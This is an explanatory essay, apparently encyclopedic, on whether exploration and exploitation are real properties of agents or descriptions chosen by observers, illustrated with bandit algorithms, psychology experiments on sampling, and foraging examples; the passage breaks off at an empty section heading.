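# Are exploration and exploitation properties of agents or descriptions chosen by observers?

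## What exploring and exploiting mean, and what is in dispute

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. When an agent does not know everything about its options, it can explore, which means acting to learn more about them, or exploit, which means acting on what it already knows to collect reward. Someone choosing where to eat explores by trying a new restaurant and exploits by going back to an old favourite. Statisticians, psychologists, engineers and researchers who study animal foraging all use the terms, mostly to describe a trade-off, since an evening spent at the new restaurant cannot be spent at the favourite.

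Most researchers in this area study how much an agent explores and exploits, or how much it should do of each. They assume that there is a difference to measure. People who agree on all the mathematics still disagree about whether that difference lies in the agent or only in the description an observer chooses.

### The bandit problem

The simplest setting for the trade-off is the bandit problem, a repeated choice among options ("arms") whose payoffs the chooser does not know and can learn only by trying them. William Thompson raised it in 1933 with medical trials in mind. He thought it cruel to keep allotting treatments without regard to results that had begun to favour one of them. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush tested mice in a T-shaped maze and then people on a two-lever machine similar to a casino's "one-armed bandit".

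The player faces two such machines. Machine A pays 1 with probability 0.52 and otherwise nothing, and she knows this. Machine B also pays 1 or nothing, but she doesn't know the probability and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Her *value estimate* for a machine is the reward she currently expects from a pull. It is 0.52 for A and 0.5 for B, the mean of all the probabilities that B might have. If B has paid *w* times in *n* pulls, probability theory gives a new estimate of (*w* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so seven wins in ten pulls would raise it to about 0.67. The *greedy choice* is the option with the highest value estimate, which at the start is A.

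She is uncertain about B in two ways. First, she does not know the probability that it pays, but she can learn about it by pulling. The standard deviation of her beliefs about that probability is about 0.29 before she starts and would be about 0.05 after a hundred pulls of which fifty paid. Second, even if she knew the probability exactly, she could not say whether the next pull would pay, and more data would not change that. With machine A she has only the second kind of uncertainty, because she already knows its probability, so she can learn only by pulling B.

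A *policy* is a rule that maps what the player has observed to what she does. "Always pull A" is a policy, and so is "pull B until it fails twice, then stay with A". How good a policy is depends on the *horizon*, the number of choices still to come, because information about B is useful only if she has later pulls on which to use it. A long horizon makes new information more valuable, as *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) notes in introducing an experiment on choice variability, and a short one favours exploitation. On her last pull, a player who wants winnings should take A. Over a long run, "always pull A" earns 0.52 a pull but never finds out about B, which has a 48 per cent chance of being the better machine. A player who knew B's probability from the outset and always took the better machine would average about 0.64 a pull across all the machines that B might turn out to be. The gap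 between 0.52 and 0.64 is the most that learning about B could add to a player's average winnings per pull.

### The textbook definition

Now the player pulls B. Is she exploring?

The standard answer in machine learning is that exploration and exploitation are properties of agents. According to *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an agent exploits by taking an action with the highest current value estimate, and explores by sometimes taking a different action to improve its estimates. Poole and Mackworth (2023) give the same account in their lecture slides, *Exploration and Exploitation*, and illustrate it with slot machines. Pulling the machine with the lower estimate will improve that estimate, so it seems to count as exploring.

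The definition of exploration has two parts, and readers can disagree about whether both are required. The first is that the act is not the greedy one given the agent's estimates, and the second is that the agent does it in order to learn. If the player pulls B to find out how often it pays, both parts hold. If she pulls B because her hand slipped on the way to A, or because she likes B's colour, she still departs from her estimates and gets the information, but she did not pull B in order to get it. She explored in all three cases if only the first part is required, but only in the first case if both are.

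Epsilon-greedy, the simplest exploration algorithm in the textbooks, usually chooses the option with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability epsilon it picks an option at random. The program does not estimate what it could learn from a random pick. The programmer included the random step so that the program would learn, and if the step has a purpose, it is arguably the programmer's.

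The estimates also cause trouble. A well-known trick, which the same textbook describes as optimism in the face of uncertainty, is to start the agent with unrealistically high estimates for everything it has not tried. If the player starts with an estimate of 0.9 for machine B, she will pull it as the greedy choice. She is exploiting relative to that estimate but exploring relative to the realistic one of 0.5. So "greedy" has no meaning until somebody specifies the estimate, and an agent may have more than one candidate, or none.

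Other definitions classify the cases differently. Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing exploration and exploitation with information and randomization*, contrast exploring unknown options to learn more about them with exploiting known options for immediate reward. This distinction depends on how well the player knows the machine and what she is after, not on how the estimates rank. If B's estimate were 0.6, pulling it would be greedy in the textbook's sense, but B would be just as unknown. Peterson and Verstynen (2021), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, argue that the goal of exploration should be learning for its own sake. If used as a definition, this proposal would exclude the player who samples B purely to win more afterwards, which is the case the textbook's definition is meant to cover.

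Experimenters commonly divide exploration into two kinds. In *directed exploration*, the agent chooses an option because it is informative. In *random exploration*, the agent's choices become more variable, so it gains information without aiming at any particular option. The slipped hand doesn't fit the definition of directed exploration well, and it is hard to count as random exploration either. *Random Exploration is Random* reports that random exploration, like directed exploration, seems to increase when exploring is worth more, and we would not expect ordinary slips to do that.

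### Three questions

"Is she exploring?" therefore runs together several questions that need different kinds of answer.

One dispute is whether there is any fact about whether an agent is exploring or exploiting. The textbook definition refers to the agent's estimates, which the player has by stipulation. An insect that follows a scent, or a neural network that turns inputs straight into actions, may contain nothing that counts as an estimate. If so, whether its last move was greedy according to its own estimates has no answer, however much we observe it.

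Another question is which definition determines whether a choice counts as exploration. Two observers could have the complete record of an epsilon-greedy program, including every estimate it held and every random number it drew, and still disagree about whether a random pull of B was exploration if one of them requires a purpose and the other does not. They mean different things by the word, and could settle the matter by agreeing on how to use it.

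Whether an observer can tell that a pull is exploratory is a separate question. Suppose the two observers agree to count a pull as exploratory only if the random step produced it. The program's record shows which pulls qualify, but an observer who sees only the pulls cannot be certain, since the random step may land on A, and a pull of B may mean only that B's estimate has overtaken A's. This uncertainty does not make exploration a matter of the observer's choice, because the definition is clear and there is a fact about whether each pull meets it. Better instruments might reduce the uncertainty, but they will not resolve a disagreement over what the word means.

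### Acts, modes and traits

It also matters what the word "exploratory" describes. So far it has described a single *act*, one pull of one machine. Researchers also apply it to a *mode*, a state an agent stays in for a while, and to a *trait*, a lasting tendency that distinguishes one agent from another.

*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) uses "exploration" for a mode that an agent is in. Its simulated agents explore an environment and, at each exploratory step, have some probability of switching into a "reward-driven mode". When that probability was high, the agents learned less about how one situation leads to another. They were best at reaching the reward when it was low but not zero, at roughly 0.025 to 0.05. Each agent is definitely in one mode or the other, because the experimenters programmed the switch. But an onlooker may learn little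 about the mode from a single step, since the same step could occur in either.

When exploration is treated as a trait, the unit is longer still. Reader (2015), in *Causes of individual differences in animal exploration and search*, examines exploration as something that varies between individual animals. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) models a very simple version of this idea, in which each forager has one fixed exploration rate, an epsilon-greedy tendency that natural selection has shaped to suit the animal's ecology. The paper keeps the rate fixed because adjusting it over time would require cognitive sophistication that many animals lack.

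An exploratory trait may not show in any single act. If the player at the two machines had a fixed epsilon of 0.1, and picked evenly between the machines on her random turns, she would pull B on only 5 per cent of turns while A kept the higher estimate. A more exploratory player, with an epsilon of 0.3, would pull it on 15 per cent, so a single pull is weak evidence of which player made it. A trait may also have a purpose that the single acts lack. When a forager takes random steps at a fixed rate, no random step aims at learning anything, but selection may have kept the rate where it is because animals that stray now and then find better food. The claim that the animal explores in order to learn would then be true, in a sense, of the rate, though not of any random step.

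### Does dependence on a frame make the label arbitrary?

Many who doubt that exploration is a plain fact about the agent say that it depends on something else, such as the timescale on which one looks. This dependence need not make it arbitrary whether an agent is exploring. A moving body's velocity depends on the frame of reference, but it has a definite value in any given frame.

A passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Velocity is *frame-dependent*, which means it has a definite value only once a frame of reference has been stated. The observer can choose the frame, but that choice settles the value, which anyone can then measure. Someone who says 20 is wrong in both frames.

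*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on prior commitments, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment, and that the choice of these commitments is arbitrary. *Agency in Physics* (2020) treats agency as a way of describing events that leaves out some of the physical links between a system and everything else. For example, a physicist may say that an agent freely pushed a piston to compress a gas, though the wind could have done the same work.

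*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects in a footnote that if agency depended on the frame of reference, it would be a property of perspective rather than of the system, and so not an objective feature. This inference does not hold in general, because velocity also depends on the frame and is still objective. The objection has some force, however, because physicists have a simple rule for converting a velocity from one frame to another, and they can say what stays the same in every frame, such as whether two trains collide. It is much less clear that exploration has a conversion rule. If it doesn't, "exploring at this timescale" and "exploiting at that one" may be less closely related than the velocities of one passenger measured in two frames.

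Dependence on a frame is also different from dependence on a definition. Two people who measure the passenger's motion, one from the carriage and one from the track, are measuring the same quantity. But if one person uses "exploring" to mean "not greedy" and another uses it to mean "done out of curiosity", they may be talking about different things.

### Four views

On the first view in dispute, exploration is a fact about how an agent chooses, so the player explores if the right kind of process produced her pull, whoever is watching. On the second, the label depends on the level of description, meaning the scale in space, time or organisation at which someone divides behaviour into acts and options. Mehlhorn, Newell and colleagues (2015) come close to this view in *Unpacking the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff* when they suggest that the distinction is often a framework that researchers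 apply. On the third, an ideal planner has only one aim, the largest expected total reward, and she pulls B because the best plan begins that way, as it should with as few as two pulls left. Similarly, *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports exploratory behaviour in artificial agents that had a purely greedy objective. On the fourth, exploration is a pattern that an observer can see only from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality to it.

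## The view that exploration is a fact about how an agent chooses

The strongest case that exploration belongs to the agent comes from programs whose code anyone can read. A typical bandit program has a value estimate for each option and a selection rule that uses those estimates to make a choice. Anyone with access to both can check whether a given choice went to the option with the highest estimate, and two people who check will get the same answer, whatever they hoped to find. A realist about exploration takes this as the model for all agents, including those whose internal workings no observer can see.

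### Where the exploration sits in three common rules

In epsilon-greedy, exploration happens in the random step, which the program takes with probability ε. That step can pick any of the *K* options, including the greedy one, so the program chooses the greedy option with probability 1 − ε + ε/*K* and each of the others with probability ε/*K* (*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, 2026). The paper's simulations use an ε of 0.1, so, as before, the player pulls B on 5 per cent of the turns when A has the higher estimate, however much she knows about B.

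The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, has no random step. The program gives each option an index, which is the value estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty, and chooses the option with the highest index:

index = *Q* + *c* √(ln *t* / *N*)

*Q* is the value estimate, *t* is the current turn number, *N* is the number of times the player has tried the option, and *c* is a constant the programmer sets to scale the bonus. The bonus shrinks each time she tries the option and grows slowly while she chooses others. An option she has never tried takes priority over the rest.

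Suppose *c* is 0.5, and A gets no bonus because the player already knows how often it pays. She starts with B, which she has never tried. If B fails four times in a row, its estimate falls to 0.17 and its index to 0.48. That is below A's 0.52, so on turn 5 she switches to A. While she pulls A, the logarithm grows, and on turn 8 B's index reaches 0.53 and she tries it again. B's estimate is still 0.17, because she has learned nothing about it since turn 4. Only the bonus has changed, so the realist can locate the exploration precisely in the second term of the formula.

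Thompson sampling dates from Thompson's 1933 work. On each turn, the program draws one plausible payoff probability for each machine from the player's current beliefs, then picks the machine with the highest draw. The program explores through this draw. For A, the draw is always 0.52. For B, the first draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so she pulls B with probability 0.48, which is also the probability that B is the better machine. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* that the rule always chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

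Thompson sampling differs from epsilon-greedy when, for example, an agent has tried two options 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with two successes. Epsilon-greedy would divide its experimental trials evenly between the option with 400 successes and the one with two. Thompson sampling would choose them with probabilities of about 0 and 0.18, because after 1,000 trials the former is almost certainly not the best option, while after five trials the latter still could be.

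The table gives the chance that the player pulls B on her next turn under each rule. Every row except the first assumes that she has spent her first ten turns on B.

| B's record | Value estimate for B | Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1) | UCB (*c* = 0.5) | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untried | 0.50 | 5% | 100% | 48% |
| 2 wins in 10 | 0.25 | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 wins in 10 | 0.42 | 5% | 100% | 23% |
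| 7 wins in 10 | 0.67 | 95% | 100% | 86% |

Players with the same evidence and estimates can behave differently, and the realist can point to the line of code responsible. Russo and colleagues print a purely greedy program next to Thompson sampling, and the two differ in a single line. The greedy program sets its number for each option to the mean of its beliefs, while Thompson sampling draws the number at random from those beliefs. Both programs then pick the option with the highest number.

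That difference has large effects. In Russo and colleagues' simulations, where three options gave rewards with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the greedy program did not always settle on the best option. If the worst option gave a reward on its first two trials, the program's estimate of that option's reward probability would stay above the 0.5 it still assigned to the untried options, so it would never try them.

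### Separate modes and separate goals

Some researchers have built agents with separate modes for exploring and exploiting. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) studied when game-playing programs should switch between the two. In exploit mode the programs greedily pursued the game's own reward, and in explore mode they either moved at random or pursued only a measure of novelty.

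Some versions switched blindly, for example after a fixed number of steps. Others switched when a proxy for uncertainty crossed a threshold. To compute the proxy, the program compared the reward it had predicted some steps earlier with the reward it had collected since then plus the future reward it now predicted. A large gap suggested that the program could not yet predict reward well in that part of the game.

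The researchers tested these programs on seven Atari games, five of which are known to be hard to explore, with three runs per game. Programs that switched modes within an episode, and could keep exploring for many steps at a time, scored better overall than programs that chose a mode afresh at every step, as epsilon-greedy does, or once per episode. The total share of exploratory steps was not enough to predict the score. In one comparison, two versions each explored 10 per cent of the time in bursts of ten steps, but the version that timed its bursts by the uncertainty proxy did better than the one that spaced them evenly.

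This gives the realist some support, because the modes are states of the program and the timing of the switches affected how well it learned. But the experiment doesn't show that "explore" and "exploit" are the only correct names for what the program was doing. Pîslar and colleagues chose the names when they wrote the modes, and they concede in a footnote that epsilon-greedy can be read in two ways. The same code can be described as switching into explore mode for an occasional step, or as exploring throughout training, with a slightly noisy version of the greedy policy as its only explore mode.

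Peterson and Verstynen separate the goals as well as the modes. Their agent has one policy for collecting reward and another for collecting information. Peterson and Verstynen value information by how much it changes the agent's memory, whether or not it is true or will be useful. The agent switches between the policies by a fixed rule. It follows the reward policy if its last reward was at least as large as its last gain in information minus a small threshold, which they call boredom, and otherwise follows the information policy. Neither policy involves chance, since each always picks whatever ranks highest on its own measure.

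Suppose the player applies this rule to the two machines, starting with B. She measures information by how far a result shifts her beliefs, and her boredom threshold is 0.05. Her first pull of B yields 0.19 units of information (in natural logarithms) whether it pays or not. If it fails, her reward of 0 is less than 0.14 (the information minus the threshold), so the information policy takes over and picks B, because she has nothing to learn from A. If it pays, the reward policy takes over and also picks B, because B's estimate has risen to 0.67. She therefore pulls B on turn 2 in both cases, to learn if she lost and for the reward if she won. Someone who watched only that pull couldn't tell which policy chose it, but the program's record would show it. If B keeps failing, the third loss yields only 0.04, below the threshold, so she moves to A and stays there.

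In simulated bandit tasks, this rule collected as much reward as seven other strategies, and sometimes more. The gains were small except in one task, where the best option gave poor rewards over the first 20 trials and the other strategies did little better than chance. The rule's performance also fell much less than the other strategies' did when Peterson and Verstynen set the agents' parameters at random.

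These results rest on the conjectures that reward and information are equally important for survival and that curiosity is a sufficient motive for all exploration wherever learning is possible. The simulations show that an agent built on these assumptions can do well, but not that animals are built this way, and Peterson and Verstynen say they have not shown that their account describes animal behaviour in detail. They do make testable predictions. Exploratory choices should be exactly predictable, the presence of a reward should not change how an animal explores, and behaviour should fall into well-defined periods of exploration and exploitation.

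The conjecture of equal importance matters because the rule compares a reward directly with an amount of information. If the machines paid 0.1 for a win instead of 1, a win on the first pull would no longer outweigh the information. The player would then count as exploring on turn 2 instead of exploiting, even though she pulled the same machine after the same result. A realist can answer that the weight an agent gives to reward is a fact about the agent, so a change of scale makes her a different agent. That seems right, but the program's two goals are also less separate than they look. Peterson and Verstynen derive the rule by giving the agent the larger of the reward and the information at each step, then finding the policy that maximizes the total. So the agent can also be described as always pursuing a single goal.

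### Which number is the value estimate?

The same problem affects the simpler rules. If exploring means passing over the option with the highest value estimate, someone has to say which number in the program is the estimate. UCB always picks the option with the highest index, so if the index is the estimate, UCB never explores. Thompson sampling always picks the option with the highest draw, so if the draw is the estimate, it never explores either.

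The realist can reply that the numbers have different roles in the program. A value estimate is a forecast of reward, which the program corrects when the reward arrives. After a play of B, a UCB program adjusts *Q* in response to the payoff but not the bonus, which depends only on the turn number and how many times the player has tried the machine. B's index was 0.53 on turn 8 of the earlier example, but the program never used that number as a prediction of what B would pay. Thompson sampling discards its draws after each turn but keeps and updates the beliefs it drew them from. So the value estimates are *Q* in UCB and the mean of the beliefs in Thompson sampling, and both programs sometimes explore relative to those estimates.

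This is a good reply, but it gives an awkward answer for optimistic starting values. Suppose the program again starts B at 0.9, and after each pull moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. If B fails six times in a row, the estimate falls to 0.48 and the player turns to A. If she faced a hundred unfamiliar machines that all started at 0.9 and mostly did worse than that, she would try them all, and every choice would be greedy. The program stores the 0.9 where it keeps its estimates, and corrects it against rewards like any other estimate. By the realist's own test, then, the 0.9 is the value estimate, and she has been exploiting throughout.

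Many people would say that she has been exploring. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* says that with high starting values "a greedy search will tend to explore", which makes sense only if an agent can explore without departing from its estimates. The chapter also warns that such an agent may keep rating some actions highly for a long time with no real evidence that they are good.

Neither 0.5 nor 0.9 was based on evidence, so a realist who cites that warning cannot use the lack of evidence to disqualify only 0.9 as a real estimate. The player got 0.5 by assuming that every payoff probability was equally likely. Another player, who had seen many machines like B and sincerely expected it to pay nine times in ten, could run a program with exactly the same numbers. She would pull B because she thought it was the better bet, while the first player's programmer chose 0.9 to make sure that B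 got a fair trial. Since the code is the same, the realist has to ask why somebody chose the number to tell the two players apart. Otherwise, the realist must accept that neither player explores, however many machines they try.

### What the agent would have done without the exploring part

To avoid arguing over which number counts as exploration, the realist can also remove the part of the program suspected of exploring and see whether the choice changes. With UCB, this means setting *c* to zero. On turn 8 the player would then have stayed with A, so her pull of B was exploratory. After seven wins in ten she would pull B with or without the bonus, so that pull was exploitation, even though the program added a bonus on that turn too. With Thompson sampling, the test replaces the draw with the mean, which gives exactly the greedy program that Russo and colleagues print beside it.

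But removing a part means replacing it with something. For ε and *c* the obvious replacement is zero, but an optimistic starting value has no such neutral setting. With 0.5 in place of 0.9, the player never pulls B, so the optimism looks like an exploring part. With 0.6, she still starts with B.

The realist's two replies conflict when applied to epsilon-greedy. While A has the higher estimate, the random step lands on A on 5 per cent of all turns. These pulls are exploratory if we classify a choice by the part of the program that produced it, since they came from the random step. They are not exploratory by the removal test, which asks whether the choice would have been different without that part, since she would have pulled A anyway. The second answer seems better, as she already knows everything about A. But suppose B has won seven times in ten and become the greedy choice. The random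 step now sometimes makes her pull A when she would otherwise have pulled B. By the removal test these pulls are exploratory, yet she still has nothing to learn from A. Thompson sampling also makes her pull A on about 14 per cent of turns at that point.

So a part can change the choice without being an exploring part. Removing a liking for B's colour could change what the player does, but it would be odd to call that liking an exploring part. An exploring part also seems to need to respond to what there is to learn. The bonus in UCB does this, since it shrinks as the player gains experience, but the random step in epsilon-greedy is just as likely to send her to B after a million pulls as after one. If the random step counts as exploration and the liking for a colour does not, that is because of what the programmer wanted the step for.

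A program can also contain parts of both kinds. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* uses a version of Thompson sampling that keeps every option's probability at 0.01 or higher to guarantee enough exploration. Once B has a terrible record, sampling alone would almost never select it, so nearly all the remaining pulls of B would be due to that minimum.

The result also depends on how long the part is missing. Removing the player's UCB bonus for one turn changes only a few of her choices, and those are the exploratory acts. If she had never had the bonus, she would have started with A at 0.52 and never tried B, so even her later, greedy pulls of B, after it had won seven times in ten, would not have happened. Removing the part from the start therefore shows everything the agent owes to having explored.

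Pîslar and colleagues measured what a program had learned by letting it play with its greedy policy alone. For comparison, they also trained programs that had no explore mode. They point out that a program that switches between modes may reach parts of a game it would not have reached by following either mode from the start. Once there, it may encounter much that is new to it while in exploit mode.

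### Agents with no separable part

The realist's replies work best when a program has a part with an identifiable job. Consider the policy "pull B until it fails twice, then stay with A". A player can follow it by remembering only how often B has failed. She doesn't need a value estimate, so she has none to depart from. Deleting the first half of the rule leaves "stay with A", so the removal test still finds a part that makes a difference. But someone could follow the rule to give an unknown machine a fair trial, or because she believes that B pays well, a belief she gives up after two failures. The rule itself does not determine whether its first half is for learning.

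Some learning programs are in between. They learn a preference for each option instead of estimating rewards, and choose at random in a way that favours higher preferences. In a common version, a program choosing between A and B picks A about 73 per cent of the time if A's preference is 1 higher, and adding 1,000 to both preferences would change nothing. Because preferences are not estimates of reward, we cannot directly say whether a choice was greedy with respect to a value estimate. The removal test still works, since we can replace the random choice with a rule that always takes the option with the higher preference.

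This view is much harder to apply to a neural network that turns its history of choices and results straight into the next choice. Some networks trained only for reward still seek information, and the same connections may produce both the information seeking and the pursuit of reward. An engineer could disable some connections and watch what changed. But if the network then chose badly in every respect, she would learn only how a damaged network behaves, not what the original would have done without exploring. There would still be a fact about how the network arrived at each choice, and a realist could perhaps measure how far a choice depends on what the option would reveal. But the realist would have to give up the idea that every choice came from either an exploring part or an exploiting part.

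Sometimes the part that explores lies outside the agent. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) study learning methods that do not estimate the value of single actions. These methods try out whole agents and use how each one performs to decide which to try next. Raisbeck and colleagues call a method explorative if it influences this selection to collect information, so their definition requires a purpose as well as a mechanism.

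One of their examples is Novelty Search, introduced by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, which favours agents that behave differently from those it has already tried. It scores an agent's novelty by averaging the distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours in an archive. An agent sent into a maze may follow a fixed policy that does no exploring. The novelty score is a separate part that could be removed, but it belongs to the procedure that selects the agents. The agent therefore explores if we count that procedure as the agent, but may not if we count only the thing moving through the maze.

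The score also depends on what the practitioner counts as behaviour. In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley sometimes defined behaviour as an agent's final position and sometimes as a list of its positions along the way. If two agents reach the same corner by different routes, the later one's behaviour is new only under the second definition. Raisbeck and colleagues object that this choice makes the exploration depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

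## The view that the label depends on the level of description

Researchers also have to decide what counts as exploring in cases other than Novelty Search. Mehlhorn and colleagues reviewed work on foraging, learning, mate choice and business organisations, and found that different fields identify exploration in different ways. They conclude that the distinction may often not be a choice the agent makes, and they regard it as an "explanatory framework" that researchers can apply to the agent's behaviour.

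A realist can accept the first part of this conclusion, since an agent could explore without ever choosing between exploring and exploiting. The second part is more of a challenge, and it rests on two arguments that people often conflate. One is that researchers use "exploration" with several meanings, and the other is that even with a single meaning, whether the label applies depends on the scale.

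### Three dimensions and a continuum

Mehlhorn and colleagues sort existing definitions along three dimensions. Biologists who watch animals feed usually go by the *pattern of behaviour*. An animal that keeps moving between patches of food is exploring, and one that stays in a patch is exploiting it. Researchers in machine learning usually go by the *value and uncertainty* of the options, so exploring means choosing an option with a lower estimated value or one the agent knows less about. Researchers in many fields also go by the *outcome*, and count an act as exploration if it yields information and as exploitation if it yields food or money. Some experiments separate these outcomes by letting people either watch which of two lights comes on or bet on which one will without seeing the result, but most acts outside the laboratory yield both.

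A single pull can get a different label on each dimension. Suppose the player has pulled machine B twice, lost both times, and now pulls it again. She is staying with the same machine, so by the pattern of behaviour she is exploiting. B's estimate has fallen to 0.25, below A's 0.52, and she is still unsure about B, so by value and uncertainty she is exploring. By outcome she is doing both, since the pull may win her something and will tell her more about B.

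Mehlhorn and colleagues treat each dimension as a continuum. The behavioural dimension runs from an agent that switches at every opportunity to one that never switches. Most behaviour falls in between, so an agent can explore and exploit to some extent at the same time. When behaviour is ambiguous on one dimension, they suggest looking at another. A hummingbird drinking from a flower gets nectar and information together, but we would probably call it exploratory if it also moved often between patches or knew little about the one it was in.

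That works when the other dimensions agree. If the bird moves often between patches that it knows well, someone has to decide how to weigh the movement against the knowledge, and the review gives no rule for this. The continuum itself does not make exploration depend on an observer, just as height is a matter of degree but still a fact about a person.

### Pure exploration or a gradual shift?

Psychologists have disagreed about an experiment in which the dimensions lead to different labels. In the *sampling paradigm*, a person sees two buttons on a screen. For example, one might pay $4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while the other always pays $3. She does not know the payoffs, but she can click either button as often as she likes to see what it would have paid. These samples earn her nothing. When she is ready, she makes one choice for real money.

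*Two Distinct Exploratory Behaviors in Decisions From Experience* (Hills and Hertwig, 2012) treats exploration and exploitation as separate processes in this task. While sampling, a person aims only to find out which option will serve her best, and the reward comes with the final choice. On this outcome dimension, the sampling phase is pure exploration.

Gonzalez and Dutt (2011), in *Instance-Based Learning*, measured exploration by a pattern of behaviour, the alternation rate, which is the proportion of samples on which a person switches from one button to the other. The rate was about 0.3 in the sampling paradigm and below 0.15 in a task where every click counted for money, but over roughly the first nine clicks it changed in a very similar way in both tasks. They concluded that people gradually move from exploring to exploiting in both tasks, and that one mental process explains both.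 In their model, a person remembers what each option has paid and favours the one whose remembered payoffs are better.

Mehlhorn, Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the two sides disagree because they use different dimensions. This explains only part of the disagreement, because Hills and Hertwig also use the alternation rate and deny that it falls. They argue that the apparent fall comes from averaging over people who stop at different times. Suppose one person switches on half of her samples and stops after ten, while another switches on a tenth of his and stops after forty. Their average rate is 30 per cent for the first ten samples and 10 per cent after that, although neither person's rate has changed.

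In both data sets that Hills and Hertwig re-examined, people who alternated more took fewer samples. When Hills and Hertwig divided each person's samples into ten equal parts, the average rate of alternation stayed roughly constant. They also compared the last quarter of each person's samples with the first. In one data set, 23 people alternated less by the end and 22 alternated more. In the other, 18 alternated less and 20 alternated more. In the task where every click counted, 98 of 100 people alternated less by the end.

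Gonzalez and Dutt returned to the question in *Exploration and exploitation during information search and consequential choice* (2016), with data from 74 people. The alternation rate fell from 0.40 at the second sample to 0.23 at the tenth. It also fell in both groups when they separated people who alternated a lot from people who alternated little. That split reduces the mixing that Hills and Hertwig object to but does not remove it, since people in the same group can still differ in how long they sample. Gonzalez and Dutt say that their earlier reply to Hills and Hertwig controlled for the number of samples and still found a fall.

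Better data could settle whether individuals alternate less as they go on, but not the whole dispute. If everyone did alternate less, Hills and Hertwig could still call the whole phase exploration, because the last sample, like the first, yields information and no money. If nobody did, someone who judged strictly by behaviour would have to say that a person who switches on one sample in ten has been mostly exploiting from the start.

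The outcome dimension seems the better guide in this case. If the player could practise on her two machines for free, she would pull B every time, because she already knows how often A pays. Her alternation rate would be zero even though she was pulling only to learn, so staying with an option can be a way of studying it. In earlier experiments, Hills and Hertwig found that people who switched less were more likely to end up choosing the option that wins in the long run.

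Gonzalez and Dutt also argue that people would take more samples than they do if they sampled only for information. They point out that sampling takes time, and that people took about twice as many samples when another group of researchers raised the payoffs. But the time it takes explains why people stop sampling, and does not make the samples they do take exploitation, just as someone who pays for a guidebook is still only getting information. And it makes sense to gather more information when more money depends on the choice.

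### How big is a patch?

The two sides in that dispute apply different standards to the same clicks over the same period. In Mehlhorn and colleagues' hummingbird example, by contrast, the answer can change even when the standard stays the same.

Suppose everyone agrees to define the terms by behaviour, so that a bird exploits while it stays in a patch and explores when it moves to another. This definition does not specify how big a patch is, so the same flight can fit either label. A hummingbird flying from one flower to the next in a meadow is exploring if each flower counts as a patch, but exploiting if the whole meadow counts as one.

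The table shows how much this can matter. Two birds each visit all twelve flowers in a meadow, which grow in three clumps of four, so each bird makes eleven moves. One bird visits every flower in a clump before moving to the next, while the other flies to a different clump on every move.

| What counts as a patch | Moves to a new patch: bird that finishes each clump | Moves to a new patch: bird that changes clump each time |
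|---|---|---|
| A flower | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| A clump | 2 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| The meadow | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

Velocities have a rule for converting between frames, and exploration has something similar on the behavioural dimension. Anyone with a map of the meadow and a list of the visits can work out every figure in the table. A bird that changes clump must also change flower, so the number of moves that count as exploration can never rise as the patch gets bigger. But the figure for one scale does not determine the figure for the next. Both birds change flower on every move, yet one of them hardly ever changes clump.

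Scale affects the other dimensions differently. As Mehlhorn and colleagues point out, a bird that stays at a single flower still learns something about that flower and others nearby, so judged by outcome, it is partly exploring whatever the size of the patch. Uncertainty can also differ between scales. A bird may know that six in ten flowers in a clump hold nectar without knowing which ones, so it is uncertain about the next flower but not about the clump as a whole.

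Mehlhorn and colleagues take the hummingbird example to show that our understanding of a situation depends on the dimension we consider. This repeats the argument from meaning, but the example does not depend on that argument. Agreeing on a definition would settle a dispute about meaning, but if the definition referred to patches, the scale would still be undecided.

People can disagree about whether a movement is exploration or exploitation even when it looks the same at every scale. In a Lévy walk, which is one such movement, an animal or robot takes a series of straight steps, and the probability of a step of length *l* is proportional to *l*^−*μ*, where *μ* is a fixed number. If *μ* is 2, steps ten times as long are about a hundred times as rare, whether we compare 1 metre with 10 or 100 metres with 1,000. Mehlhorn and colleagues see no clear distinction between exploration and exploitation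 in such a walk, because the walker takes no account of whether it has found anything. Engineers nevertheless use *μ* to balance the two in groups of robots, according to *Balancing Collective Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Agent and Multi-Robot Systems* (Kwa, Kit and Bouffanais, 2022), which associates low values, where long steps are more common, with exploration.

### The shopper

Mehlhorn and colleagues' other main example is a person shopping for food. If she walks down an unfamiliar aisle in her usual supermarket, she explores aisles but exploits the supermarket. If she tries a new supermarket, she explores supermarkets but exploits a familiar kind of shop, since she could have gone to a market instead. Her methods of choosing also have levels. She may pick aisles by her usual rule of thumb or try a new one, and she may also consider changing how she picks her rules.

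One trip can have two labels without contradiction, because each label refers to a different set of options. These sets do not have to be nested like flowers within clumps. Suppose the shopper enters a shop for the first time and buys the cereal she always buys. She is exploring shops and exploiting a familiar cereal, and someone who looked at only the shop or only the cereal would miss one of the two. In the hummingbird example, choosing a larger patch could only change the label from exploration to exploitation, but here moving from the cereal to the shop changes it from exploitation to exploration.

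The shopper also differs from the hummingbird in that she may have decided which shop to visit before she thought about aisles. If so, the levels are steps in her own decision that the researcher has found. But the size of the hummingbird's patch may only be a choice about how to record its flights.

### Longer periods and larger groups

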